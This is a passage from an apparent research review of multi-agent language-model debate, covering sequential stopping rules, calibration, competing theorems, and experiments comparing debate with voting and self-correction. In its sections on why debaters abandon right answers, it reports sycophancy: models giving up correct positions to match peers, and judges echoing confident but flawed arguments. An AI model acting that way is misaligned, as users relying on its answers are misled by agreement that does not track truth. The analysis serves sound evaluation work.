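−0.58 + 2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s)

| First score | Evidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +4.71 | stop, converged |
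| 0.65 | +1.50 | continue |
| 0.55 | +0.32 | continue |
| 0.20 | −3.93 | stop, unresolved |

A first score above about 0.76 or below about 0.27 ends the debate at once. Otherwise, the debate continues and each round's score contributes to a running total. If the judge gives 0.55, then 0.60, then 0.70, the total goes from 0.32 to 1.22 to 3.36, and the debate stops after round three.

The lower boundary is strange in a debate because a score of 0.20 stops the test after one round, even though it means that the debaters disagree sharply, which is when more discussion would seem most useful. This happens because Wald's test assumes that a debate is either converged or not throughout, and that the scores are only evidence of which. That assumption is reasonable for a batch of factory parts, whose quality doesn't change during inspection, but debaters are supposed to change their minds. Morandi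 suggests passing unresolved cases to a stronger model or a person, which makes sense if the disagreement would have lasted, but one early score is weak evidence that it would.

The test takes fewer rounds when the two distributions differ more. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence that one round adds when the debate has converged. In the example, the divergence is 1.99. Wald's approximation divides 2.65 (the boundary of 2.94, adjusted for the error rates) by 1.99, which gives an average of 1.33 rounds. Morandi's simulations took 2.34 rounds on average, because the total evidence usually overshoots the boundary. When Morandi made the distributions more alike, with a divergence of 0.70, the average rose to 4.68 rounds, and 14.2 percent of the simulated debates reached the cap.

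In the main simulation, the test averaged 2.38 rounds and identified the right hypothesis 98.3 percent of the time. But Morandi chose the distributions to produce round counts in a planned range, so the simulation shows how the test performs if the judge's scores are informative and doesn't check whether they are.

### Calibrating the score on real debates

Morandi ran debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 also serving as the judge. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

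Calibration means estimating the two distributions from debates with known outcomes. For each question set, Morandi took 40 questions from outside the main test, ran their debates up to the cap, and separated the scores by whether the final answer was right. For each group, the program then chose the Beta distribution with the same average and variance as the scores.

This changes the test's hypotheses from "converged" and "not converged" to "heading for a right answer" and "heading for a wrong one". Users want to know whether the answer will be right, but the test works only if the judge's scores differ between debates heading for right answers and debates heading for wrong ones.

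| | Average score, wrong answers | Average score, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| MMLU | 0.95 | 0.93 |

On GSM8K, the debaters' agreement scores differed a lot between right and wrong answers. On MMLU, the debaters agreed almost completely in both cases, and their average agreement score was slightly higher when they were wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* reported a similar result with small models: debate raised agreement within teams to as much as 90.1 percent, while accuracy fell below that of simpler methods.

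The calibration samples look too small for these estimates. These models get about 99 percent of GSM8K questions right, so 40 questions would contain, on average, less than one wrong answer. On MMLU, there would be two or three. The distribution for wrong answers must come from very few debates, perhaps only one for GSM8K, even if each debate supplies several scores. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates for practical use, but for models this accurate, the number of wrong answers matters more than the total number of debates.

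The GSM8K calibration shows that the test can greatly overstate the odds that an answer is right. One test question asks how many children are in a park with 6 girls and twice as many boys. All three debaters answered 18, and the judge gave a score of 1.00. Under the fitted distributions, this score added 266.7 to the total, about 90 times what the test needed to stop. That implies odds of more than 10 to the power of 115 to one that the answer is right. A sample of 40 questions can't support odds that high, and the test would give the same odds if all three debaters agreed on a wrong answer.

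### The real test, and whether it was a debate

Morandi then compared three methods on 200 questions from each set: a majority vote over the three models' first answers, a debate that always ran five rounds, and a debate that Wald's test could stop.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round vote | 99.0% | 3.00 | 94.4% | 3.00 |
| Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 15.00 | 93.8% | 15.00 |
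| Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test stopped the debate after an average of 1.01 rounds and 4.06 calls, which is 73 percent fewer calls than five fixed rounds. Accuracy was 2 percentage points lower, or about four questions.

But on 98 percent of the questions, the debate stopped before any model had read another's answer. A typical case used four calls, one to each of the three models and one to the judge. In practice, the system took a vote and then used the judge to confirm that the votes agreed, which a program could have done by comparing three numbers, without another model call.

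The saving therefore came from not debating. The one-round vote used three calls and scored 99.0 percent. The drop to 97.0 percent is probably mostly chance, since the two methods did nearly the same thing on nearly every question and the judge's call didn't change the answer. Morandi calculates that differences of up to about 4.4 points could be due to chance, so none of the differences between methods is significant. Morandi also acknowledges that five rounds of debate brought no measurable benefit over the vote, so a good stopping rule had no benefit to preserve.

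On MMLU, the test failed in the opposite direction. It ran to the cap of eight rounds on 99.5 percent of questions and used 2.1 times as many calls as five fixed rounds, with about the same accuracy. This happened because, under the fitted distributions, a perfect score of 1.00 adds only about 0.07 to the total, so even eight perfect scores fall far short of the 2.94 threshold. In the simulation, which used invented distributions for the same exam, only 0.4 percent of debates reached the cap.

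Scores that can't separate right answers from wrong ones give no more reason to continue than to stop, and stopping uses fewer calls. Morandi argues that the test was right not to stop because its scores had this flaw. That is a fair reading of the statistics but a poor reason to use 32 calls on a question. The flaw was already visible in the calibration, and a developer who sees there that right and wrong answers get the same scores can discard the stopping rule before running it.

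Morandi suggests that the scores might become informative if the judge read the whole debate instead of only the final positions, or if the scores took account of the models' confidence in each word. Neither idea has been tested yet. The difference between the question sets may also be due to format. Three models that make different arithmetic mistakes will usually reach different numbers, but on a four-option question they can easily pick the same wrong letter.

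### When one round echoes the last

Adding up the evidence from each round assumes that the scores are independent, given whether the debate has converged. Scores from debate rounds aren't independent, because the debaters in round two have read round one and often repeat it.

In the worked example, a first score of 0.65 adds 1.50 to the total, which isn't enough to stop. If nobody says anything new in round two and the judge gives 0.65 again, the total becomes 2.99, just past the boundary. The test then signals convergence only because the program has counted the same evidence twice.

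Morandi simulated this by making each score depend partly on the one before, and used a correlation to set how strongly. The target for both error rates was 5 percent.

| Correlation between rounds | False convergence | Missed convergence | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.38 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.9% | not given |
| 0.41 | 4.4% | 4.8% | 2.58 |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 2.69 |

When rounds are independent, the overshoot keeps the rate of false convergence well below the 5 percent target. At a correlation of 0.6, false convergence is more than four times as common, but this is only slightly above the target. Morandi considers correlations between 0.2 and 0.5 plausible for real debates and concludes that the test remains a useful approximation.

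That range is an assumption. Once all the debaters agree, the judge may give nearly the same score in every later round, and the correlation could be much higher. The simulation also keeps each debate in one state throughout, so it doesn't cover debaters who start out disagreeing and gradually reach agreement.

*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) applies a similar likelihood-ratio rule to repeated answers from a single model, to find the answer that model gives most often. The independence assumption is much easier to defend there than in a debate, because no call reads another call's output.

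### Guarantees for dependent rounds

The e-process is a statistical tool that allows for dependence. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses it to decide when a single model can stop reasoning. Its value changes like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis, such as "this debate has not converged". If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's expected total is at most one dollar at any stopping point. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1 in 20. A program can therefore check the total any number of times and stop when it reaches 20.

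The rounds may depend on each other as long as each bet is fair given everything that came before. Setting a fair bet requires knowing what score to expect next if the debate hasn't converged, given its history so far. Morandi's calibration doesn't estimate this because it fits one distribution to all rounds. E-processes would give Wald's test a sounder basis, but only with more detailed data about how debates unfold.

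Another approach is to calibrate each round separately. In *From Debate to Decision*, three models each assign a probability to every option, and the system averages them and keeps every option whose average is above a cutoff. It uses questions with known answers to set the cutoff so that the correct answer is among the options kept in at least 95 percent of cases. If only one option is left, the system acts on it, and otherwise it refers the question to a person.

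The cutoffs show how much the meaning of a probability varies by subject. In the fourth and final round, an option in mathematics needed an average probability of at least 26 percent to stay on the list, and lists averaged 1.01 options. In law, 0.3 percent was enough, and lists averaged 6.91 of the ten options. The models had so often given the correct legal answer a tiny probability that the program could rule out few options.

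The 95 percent guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance. It doesn't hold for a system that stops at the first round with only one option left, because each round is another chance to stop on a wrong answer. Ordinary statistical tests have the same problem when results are checked repeatedly.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, offer a way around it. They first run complete four-round debates on questions with known answers. For each round, they record the average probability of the leading answer, its lead over the runner-up, and whether it was right. When a new debate reaches the same round, the program does the following:

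1. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 past debates that looked most similar at that point.
2. It calculates the share of them in which the leading answer was right.
3. It subtracts one allowance for imperfect similarity and another for sampling error.
4. It acts on the answer if the result is above a threshold, and otherwise continues the debate. If the result is still too low after round four, it refers the question to a person.

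The rounds of a debate can depend on each other in any way, because the sampling allowance covers all four rounds and all three group sizes at once. With Wang and colleagues' settings, this allowance is 0.153 for 128 past debates and 0.077 for 512, so even if all 512 similar debates had ended with the right answer, the program could credit the new one with a reliability of at most 92.3 percent. After adding their other allowances, the method cannot guarantee a rate of wrong actions below about 12.7 percent of all questions.

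The guarantees in the experiments were looser still. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro exam, Wang and colleagues allowed wrong actions on up to 38 percent of questions. The debaters' final answers were wrong on only 16 percent, so a system that always acted on them would have stayed within the limit. The method did much better than its guarantee. It acted on 71.1 percent of the questions, after 2.2 rounds on average, and was right on 93.9 percent of those. Stopping when all the debaters agreed led to action on 94.5 percent of questions, with 84.5 percent accuracy.

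Most of this improvement came from acting less often. When Wang and colleagues tuned a plain cutoff on the leading answer's probability to act about as often as their method, it was right 93.8 percent of the time, practically the same as their method. The cutoff also needs questions with known answers, and it comes with no guarantee. But a fact-checking team with a few hundred labelled claims could set one in an afternoon, and this evidence suggests it would decide when to trust a debate about as well.

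## Does agreement mean that the answer is right?

Agreement is strong evidence when models reach the same answer separately, and much weaker evidence after they have read each other's answers. Suppose seven models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If all seven independently answer "yes", the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the power of 7, or about 17 to 1. If six of them copied the seventh, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as for one model.

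When debaters read each other's answers, their agreement becomes less informative, but reading each other's arguments might lead them to a better answer. Two theoretical papers disagree about whether the arguments make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues, whose stopping rule tracks how many members of a panel are right, argue that debate is more accurate than a vote on the panel's first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate doesn't, on average, make the panel's members more likely to be right.

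### The argument that debate beats voting

Hu and colleagues assume that each debater answers according to a "concept", meaning a way of understanding the task. In the rolling-circles puzzle, one concept would be to divide one circumference by the other, and another would be to follow the centre of the moving circle. A debater doesn't know which concept is right, so it gives each one a probability and updates it after reading the other responses. By Bayes' rule, its belief in a concept is proportional to

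P(concept) × P(task | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept)

The proof needs five assumptions:

- The right concept leads to the right answer more often than any other concept does.
- The task is more probable under the right concept than under any other.
- Every debater starts by giving every concept some probability.
- Given the concept, the responses are independent of each other.
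- At least one first response is sound, meaning that it is more probable under the right concept than under any other.

Agents that read a sound response believe more strongly in the right concept and are more likely to answer correctly in the next round. Hu and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises in every round and that the final vote is therefore more accurate than the first.

Two steps in this argument look weak. First, a sound response raises a debater's belief in the right concept, but the other responses can lower it by more. Suppose a debater who has read the task considers two concepts equally probable. One response is three times as probable under the right concept as under the wrong one, and each of the other six is twice as probable under the wrong one. The odds on the right concept are then 3 to 64, so the debater's belief in it falls from 50 percent to about 4.5 percent.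 The assumptions allow this because they require only one sound response.

The proof also assumes that the first vote is about as accurate as an average debater, apart from an error that becomes negligible in large panels. But if seven independent debaters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 71 percent of the time, and the advantage grows with the size of the panel. The proof therefore compares debate with a baseline less accurate than an actual majority vote.

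### The argument that debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues represent a debater's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. A debater with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.6. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every debater who gave that answer, including itself. If c of five debaters were right, its new belief in the right answer is

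(6 + c) / (10 + 5)

| Debaters who were right | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 47% |
| 2 | 23% | 53% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% |
| 4 | 26% | 67% |
| 5 | 8% | 73% |

On average, three of the five are right, and (6 + 3) / 15 is 0.6 again. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the expected belief stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In symbols, if p(t) is a debater's belief in the right answer after round t, the theorem is

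E[p(t) | all beliefs after round t − 1] = p(t − 1)

The theorem's one condition is that a debater's belief must equal the average belief of the debaters whose answers it reads, counting itself. Identical debaters who all read each other's answers meet this condition, but debaters in a ring, who read only their neighbours' answers, may not.

Beliefs in this model also settle, because each round changes them less than the one before. Five new answers make up a third of the total weight after the first round, a quarter after the second and a fifth after the third. Chance determines where the belief settles. A rule that ends a debate once beliefs stop changing would therefore eventually end every debate, whether the answer was right or wrong.

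Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote over enough independent answers almost always picks the right one if the right answer is more probable than any other. Their bound is too loose to be much use for small panels. For five debaters who are each right 60 percent of the time, it gives a minimum of 9.5 percent for the chance of a correct vote, while the exact figure is 68 percent.

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what a debater learns from a response. In Choi and colleagues' model, a debater learns only the answer, so "Four, because the trip around B adds a turn" counts exactly as much as "four". In Hu and colleagues' model, a debater learns from the whole response, so one good argument can outweigh several bad ones. Each paper comes close to assuming its conclusion, since Choi and colleagues leave out the arguments that are supposed to make debate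 work, while Hu and colleagues assume that debaters can recognise good ones.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if debaters copy each other or share strong biases. Debaters can copy each other from the second round on, and seven instances of the same model probably share biases. A debater that treats seven similar responses as seven independent pieces of evidence will then be overconfident.

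### How well the theorems fit the data

Hu and colleagues compared a vote over their seven judges' first answers with a debate of up to ten rounds. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the vote, then of the debate. For the last two sets, which include images, "Qwen" refers to the version that can read images.

| Question set | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
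| BIG-Bench | 70.8 → 71.1 | 76.6 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 74.0 | 81.5 → 82.3 |
| JudgeBench | 54.6 → 56.7 | 59.5 → 59.7 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 66.1 → 68.1 |
| LLMBar | 57.8 → 58.8 | 66.2 → 69.8 | 60.3 → 62.6 | 77.8 → 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.2 → 41.6 | 62.4 → 58.5 | 53.9 → 55.3 | 72.0 → 74.3 |
| MLLM-Judge | 61.6 → 62.8 | 60.9 → 60.4 | – | 68.0 → 69.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 85.0 → 85.0 | 68.4 → 67.7 | – | 83.5 → 85.7 |

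Debate did better than the vote in 15 of the 22 pairings, worse in six and the same in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because the losses tended to be larger than the gains. On LLMBar, where the task is to pick the response that better follows an instruction, debate raised Gemini's accuracy by about 4 points. On BIG-Bench, where the task is to say whether statements about sports are plausible, it lowered Llama's by 7.8 points.

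Hu and colleagues explain that judges mostly agree from the start on simple tasks like this one, which leaves debate little to improve. That would explain a gain of zero, but not a loss of 7.8 points. A single Llama call scored 78.7 percent, so the panel did worse after debating than one member did alone. Either the theorem's assumptions don't hold for these debates or the weak steps in the proof matter in practice.

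Choi and colleagues tested panels of five on seven question sets, using two small models. Two rounds of debate beat a vote on the first answers in six of the 14 pairings of model and question set, each time by less than 3 points. Debate tied in one pairing and lost in seven. The largest loss was on arithmetic, where five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.0 percent by voting, 76.0 percent after two rounds of debate and 67.0 percent after five.

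Choi and colleagues' theorem doesn't fit their results perfectly. It treats debate as a martingale, which means the debaters' average accuracy should stay flat from round to round. Accuracy does stay roughly flat on most question sets, but on formal logic Qwen's average fell from 49.4 percent after the first round to 40.5 percent after the fifth. The published averages also leave out the change during the first exchange of answers. Single Qwen calls were right on 81.4 percent of the arithmetic questions, while debaters who had read each other's answers once were right on 54.0 percent, a 27-point drop that shouldn't happen in a process with no drift. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer ones, but Choi and colleagues don't test this.

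Choi and colleagues found that the way a program reads the answers can reverse the result. On grade-school maths, using the method from Du and colleagues' 2023 experiments, debate beat the vote by 75.3 to 67.0 percent. When Choi and colleagues told the debaters to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0 to 88.7 percent. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore come from programs that marked correct answers as wrong.

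### All right or all wrong

By round 2 on JudgeBench, Hu and colleagues' seven-judge panels had moved towards having every judge right or every judge wrong. The pattern was similar on the other question sets.

Debate can be less accurate than a vote without making the average debater any worse, because a unanimous panel is right exactly as often as its average member. If debaters are right 60 percent of the time and debate doesn't change that average, then 60 percent of the unanimous panels are right. A vote among five independent debaters would have been right 68 percent of the time. The comparison reverses on questions where each debater is right only 40 percent of the time and all the wrong debaters give the same answer. The unanimous panel is then right 40 percent of the time and the vote 32 percent.

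Suppose many panels each start with five right answers and two wrong ones. If debate makes every panel unanimous but leaves the average share of right answers unchanged, five in seven panels must end with only right answers and two in seven with only wrong ones. Those two in seven abandoned a correct majority, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right for every panel.

Real panels don't behave exactly like this. If a panel is nearly unanimous after a debate, comparing its accuracy with that of a single call shows roughly whether the discussion helped its members. Gemini's panels scored 3.5 points higher than its single calls on average, and on JudgeBench they scored 68.1 percent compared with 63.7 percent. Part of that gain may come from voting in panels that hadn't become unanimous, but it suggests that sound arguments had some extra influence. Llama's accuracy fell from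 78.7 to 74.0 percent on BIG-Bench, which suggests that unsound arguments sometimes have extra influence too.

Even Gemini's panels were wrong on about 32 percent of the JudgeBench pairs. If all the panels were unanimous by the end, a rule that ends debate at unanimity would have accepted all of those errors.

### Why debaters abandon right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports on ten teams of three debaters, made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in different combinations. Each team debated for two rounds on three question sets. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases and raised it in nine. On commonsense questions, it lowered accuracy for every team. The largest loss was on the MMLU exam, where a team of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent. A team with one copy of each model gained 5.6 points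 on the same exam, so debate can still help a team with a weaker member.

Across all the debates, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Debaters were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else on the team shared it. Telling debaters that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases increased them.

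One suspected cause is sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines it for debates as agreeing so readily that a model neglects its assigned job. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct position to match the others, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident argument despite its errors. According to the summary in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the study found that disagreement falls as a debate goes on, and that this decline is associated with lower accuracy. The result is premature consensus, in which debaters give way before they have settled the question.

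Giving way isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose three debaters each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If one disagrees with the other two, it is right only 40 percent of the time, so it should switch unless it has a better argument. Switching to the majority also can't change the result of a vote, so debate can do worse than the first vote only if debaters leave a correct majority.

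Choi and colleagues' experiments support this. They made each Qwen debater copy the previous round's majority answer with 30 percent probability. After five rounds, average accuracy over the seven question sets was 75.8 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for ordinary debate and 76.9 percent for a vote on the first answers. More conformity made the debates more accurate, which doesn't fit well with the idea that debate fails because debaters follow the majority. In another version, a program with the answer key froze each correct answer as soon as a debater gave it, and accuracy reached 82.9 percent. Debaters can guess right answers to multiple-choice questions, so that figure overstates what they knew, but they did often change right answers they had already given.

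### Separating the peers from the extra text

A debater might change its answer because another debater persuaded it, because it had a second chance to think, or because a long prompt confused it. *The Cost of Consensus* separates these effects by running teams of ten copies of one small model for three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy reads the answers and short explanations of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each copy sees only its own previous answer and a request to revise it. In the noise condition, each copy reads explanations of unrelated problems. All three conditions end with a vote.

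The maths problems are grade-school questions with unusually large numbers, and the exam questions come from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics.

| Model and questions | Single call | Self-correction | Noise | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
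| Qwen2.5-7B, exam | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama are small enough that they could be due to chance. For Qwen, explanations of unrelated problems were more useful than explanations of the problem being debated. The unrelated explanations were still coherent arithmetic or exam reasoning, so the debaters may have learned something from them, but the result doesn't support the idea that reading relevant arguments helps.

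Ministral's result on the maths problems is the most extreme. It scored 20.7 percent with debate, 24.7 percent with a single call and 48.3 percent with self-correction. The noise condition also scored 17 points below self-correction, so most of the 27.6-point gap between debate and self-correction appeared even without relevant arguments. Reading the other debaters' work on the same problem accounts for roughly the remaining 10.6 points.

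Ministral succeeded with self-correction but failed with debate in 100 cases. In 96 percent of them, at least one debater had the right answer in the first round, and in 56 percent a majority did.

Conformity doesn't explain this case well, because after three rounds an average of only 42.3 percent of Ministral's debaters shared the leading answer, compared with 55.2 percent after self-correction. The paper's explanation is "contextual fragility", meaning that the longer prompt disrupts the model's reasoning.

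Some failures have simpler causes. In an earlier test on the exam questions, the researchers limited each response to 350 tokens. By the third round of debate, 82.2 percent of Ministral's responses had hit the limit before giving a readable answer, and debate scored 40.7 percent. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens brought the score to 62.0 percent. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy might have blamed peer pressure for most of that difference.

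### How often answers changed in each direction

The study also reports how often debaters abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. The last two columns give the average share of debaters who held the most common answer at the end.

| Model and questions | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Agreement after debate | Agreement after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
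| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 6.9% | 18.8% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 70.0% | 10.7% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 10.9% | 8.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam | 12.9% | 18.9% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam | 14.8% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam | 21.4% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate barely changed Qwen's accuracy on the exam, because the rates in the first two columns apply to different numbers of answers. About 60 percent of Qwen's answers were right. Abandoning 12.9 percent of those lowers accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and correcting 18.9 percent of the other 40 percent raises it by 7.6. The changes almost exactly cancel, as Choi and colleagues' theorem predicts. *The Cost of Consensus* compares the two rates directly, so it concludes that debate helped Qwen and attributes the team's low accuracy to the vote.

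On the exam, Llama's debaters were 15.6 points closer to unanimity after debating than after self-correction, but their team's accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

The paper reports "modal sycophancy" of up to 85.5 percent among the 7–8B models. Its appendix defines this rate as the share of debaters whose answer matches the most common one among their peers, whether or not they changed it. The rate therefore includes debaters who agreed from the beginning, although the paper describes it as debaters abandoning their own reasoning for the majority's answer.

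A test with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, shows the problem. Its debaters changed only 2.2 to 6.1 percent of their answers per round, yet their "sycophancy" was between 93.8 and 97.4 percent, mostly because they had agreed from the start. On the exam questions, accuracy was 86.0 percent for a vote on the first answers, 87.0 percent for self-correction and 90.0 percent for debate. On the maths problems, debate lowered accuracy from 73.0 to 72.0 percent. With one model and 100 questions per set, these differences are too small to show that reasoning models benefit from debate, but there is no sign of a collapse like Ministral's.

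Qian found similar stability in newer and larger models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions. Debaters' first and last positions were the same option in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of cases. Opinion questions have no right answer, so we can't tell from this whether the debaters should have changed their positions. If newer models also hold their positions on factual questions, they will abandon fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones.

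### What an agreement rule can certify

A stopping rule based on agreement can show that another round is unlikely to change the result. *The Cost of Consensus* tests a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the maths problems. By the third round, an average of 96.5 percent of the debaters shared the leading answer, and no team had changed its answer since the second, so the third round could have been skipped.

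The teams were right on only 58.6 percent of the problems. Self-correction scored 63.0 percent with much less agreement (79.3 percent). An agreement rule would have correctly identified that the debates were over, but anyone who took agreement as a sign of a correct answer would have been wrong about two times in five.

Agreement can also rise without accuracy rising. In another test, the researchers varied how many of the other nine debaters each copy of Qwen2.5-7B could read. Average agreement on the exam questions was 81.6 percent when each copy could read two others and 90.1 percent when it could read all nine, but accuracy was 60.7 percent in both cases. Stated confidence doesn't help much in identifying right answers. It was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points higher after debate.

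Rules that look for agreement in what debaters write are even less reliable. Qian told debaters to take a friendly or hostile tone. Depending on the team, 70.7 to 96.3 percent of the friendly replies reported strong agreement, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 percent of the hostile ones. Debaters rarely changed their answers, so a rule based on the wording of replies would mostly detect the tone set by the prompt. Comparing the answers themselves is safer, but even that can fail to separate right from wrong, as Morandi found with frontier models on MMLU.

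Agreement is most informative before the debate, when no debater has read another's answer. A system should therefore save the first answers and report whether the panel was unanimous at the start or only became so later. Even unanimity at the start is weaker evidence than the 17-to-1 example suggests if the debaters tend to make the same mistakes.

To put a probability on an agreed answer, a fact-checking team has to measure how often unanimous panels are right. It can do this by running the panel on claims that people have already checked. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on a ten-option exam, unanimous panels were right 84.5 percent of the time. The team would need to measure this rate again for a different panel of models or a different kind of claim.

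## Does debate beat a single call, or the same number of independent calls?

Debate usually beats a single call to the same model if the model gets enough questions wrong to leave room for improvement. It rarely beats a vote over the same number of independent calls. Only the second comparison tests whether the arguing helps, because a debate also gives the system more answers to choose from than a single call does.

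### The first gains

Du and colleagues started much of the interest in panel debate with their 2023 experiments on ChatGPT. Three copies of the model answered a question separately, then each read the other two answers and updated its own, which took six calls in all. In the arithmetic task, the panel evaluated expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which is 246.

| Task | Single call | Self-review | Vote | Debate |
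|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school maths | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU exam | 63.9% | 57.7% | – | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |

Debate beat the single call by 7 to 15 points on these tasks and also did better on two chess tasks. The evidence that debate beats voting was weaker. Only three of the six tasks compared debate with a vote, and that vote appears to have counted three answers, half as many as the debate produced. On grade-school maths, debate led the vote by 4 points, but each score had a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

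Debate's lead on arithmetic was too large for that, but voting easily beat debate when Choi and colleagues later tested arithmetic on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Better prompts did as well

Two papers soon questioned whether debate was worth the extra computation. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of debate with other methods on seven question sets, three of them medical. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and tried many prompts and settings for each method.

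No method was best on all seven question sets. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, Medprompt scored highest, at 65 percent. It shows the model worked examples, shuffles the answer options and combines several answers. The panel of Du and colleagues scored 64 percent, and self-consistency and a single call each scored 60. Across all seven sets, the best single-call scores average 52.3 percent and the best panel scores 52.0.

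These are each method's best scores on the test questions, which favors methods with more settings to try. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each method's settings on some question sets and tested them on others. Most methods then beat a single call on the medical sets, where self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest, but most did worse than a single call on the other sets.

The proposer–skeptic–judge loop of Liang and colleagues did worst on MedQA. Across the question sets, its final answers were less accurate on average than the proposer's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attributed this to the skeptic, which was told to disagree even when the proposer was right. When they added a sentence to the prompt telling it to agree 90 percent of the time, accuracy rose by about 15 points on 376 MedQA questions. With this change, the loop had the best GPT-3.5 score on the full MedQA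 set.

That result is less encouraging for debate than it sounds. A skeptic that agrees nine times out of ten offers little opposition, so most of the gain probably came from removing it. The 376 questions are also part of MedQA, so the researchers partly tuned the setting on the test questions. On trick questions, where the obvious answer is wrong, more disagreement helped instead.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, asked whether one model with a better prompt could match a debate. They tested GPT-3.5 on commonsense, maths and logic questions, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

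| Method | No worked example | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| Proposer, skeptic and judge | 63.4% | 70.0% |
| Panel of three | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| Panel of six | 69.4% | 72.3% |

Without an example, the panel of three beat the single call by 4.3 points. Adding an example to the single call raised its score by 8.0 points, above every debate in the table. (The paper prints 75.63 for the single call with an example, but the three scores for that call average 75.36.) The example makes the prompt longer, but the model still answers only once.

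The logic questions resemble fact-checking, since the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. A single call scored 70.2 percent when given only the question and 73.3 percent when the prompt also described the task in detail. Wang and colleagues found that without the description, the model struggled to tell "false" from "unknown". A six-member group discussion without the description also scored 73.3 percent.

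The fixed-role loop did worse than a single call in this experiment too. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a similar split with newer models. Panel debate beat single calls on most question sets, while other versions, including an adversarial one, often did worse and sometimes fell below single calls. Most of the good results for debate therefore come from panels, so they are weak evidence for a system with a proposer and a skeptic. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) finds problems with both formats and reports better results on error detection when debaters cooperate.

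### Twenty-three small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* is the largest comparison at a matched number of calls. It tested 23 openly available models from 2026 and earlier, comparing a three-round debate between three debaters with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives averages over the 23 models.

| Questions | Single model | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
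| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (exam) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
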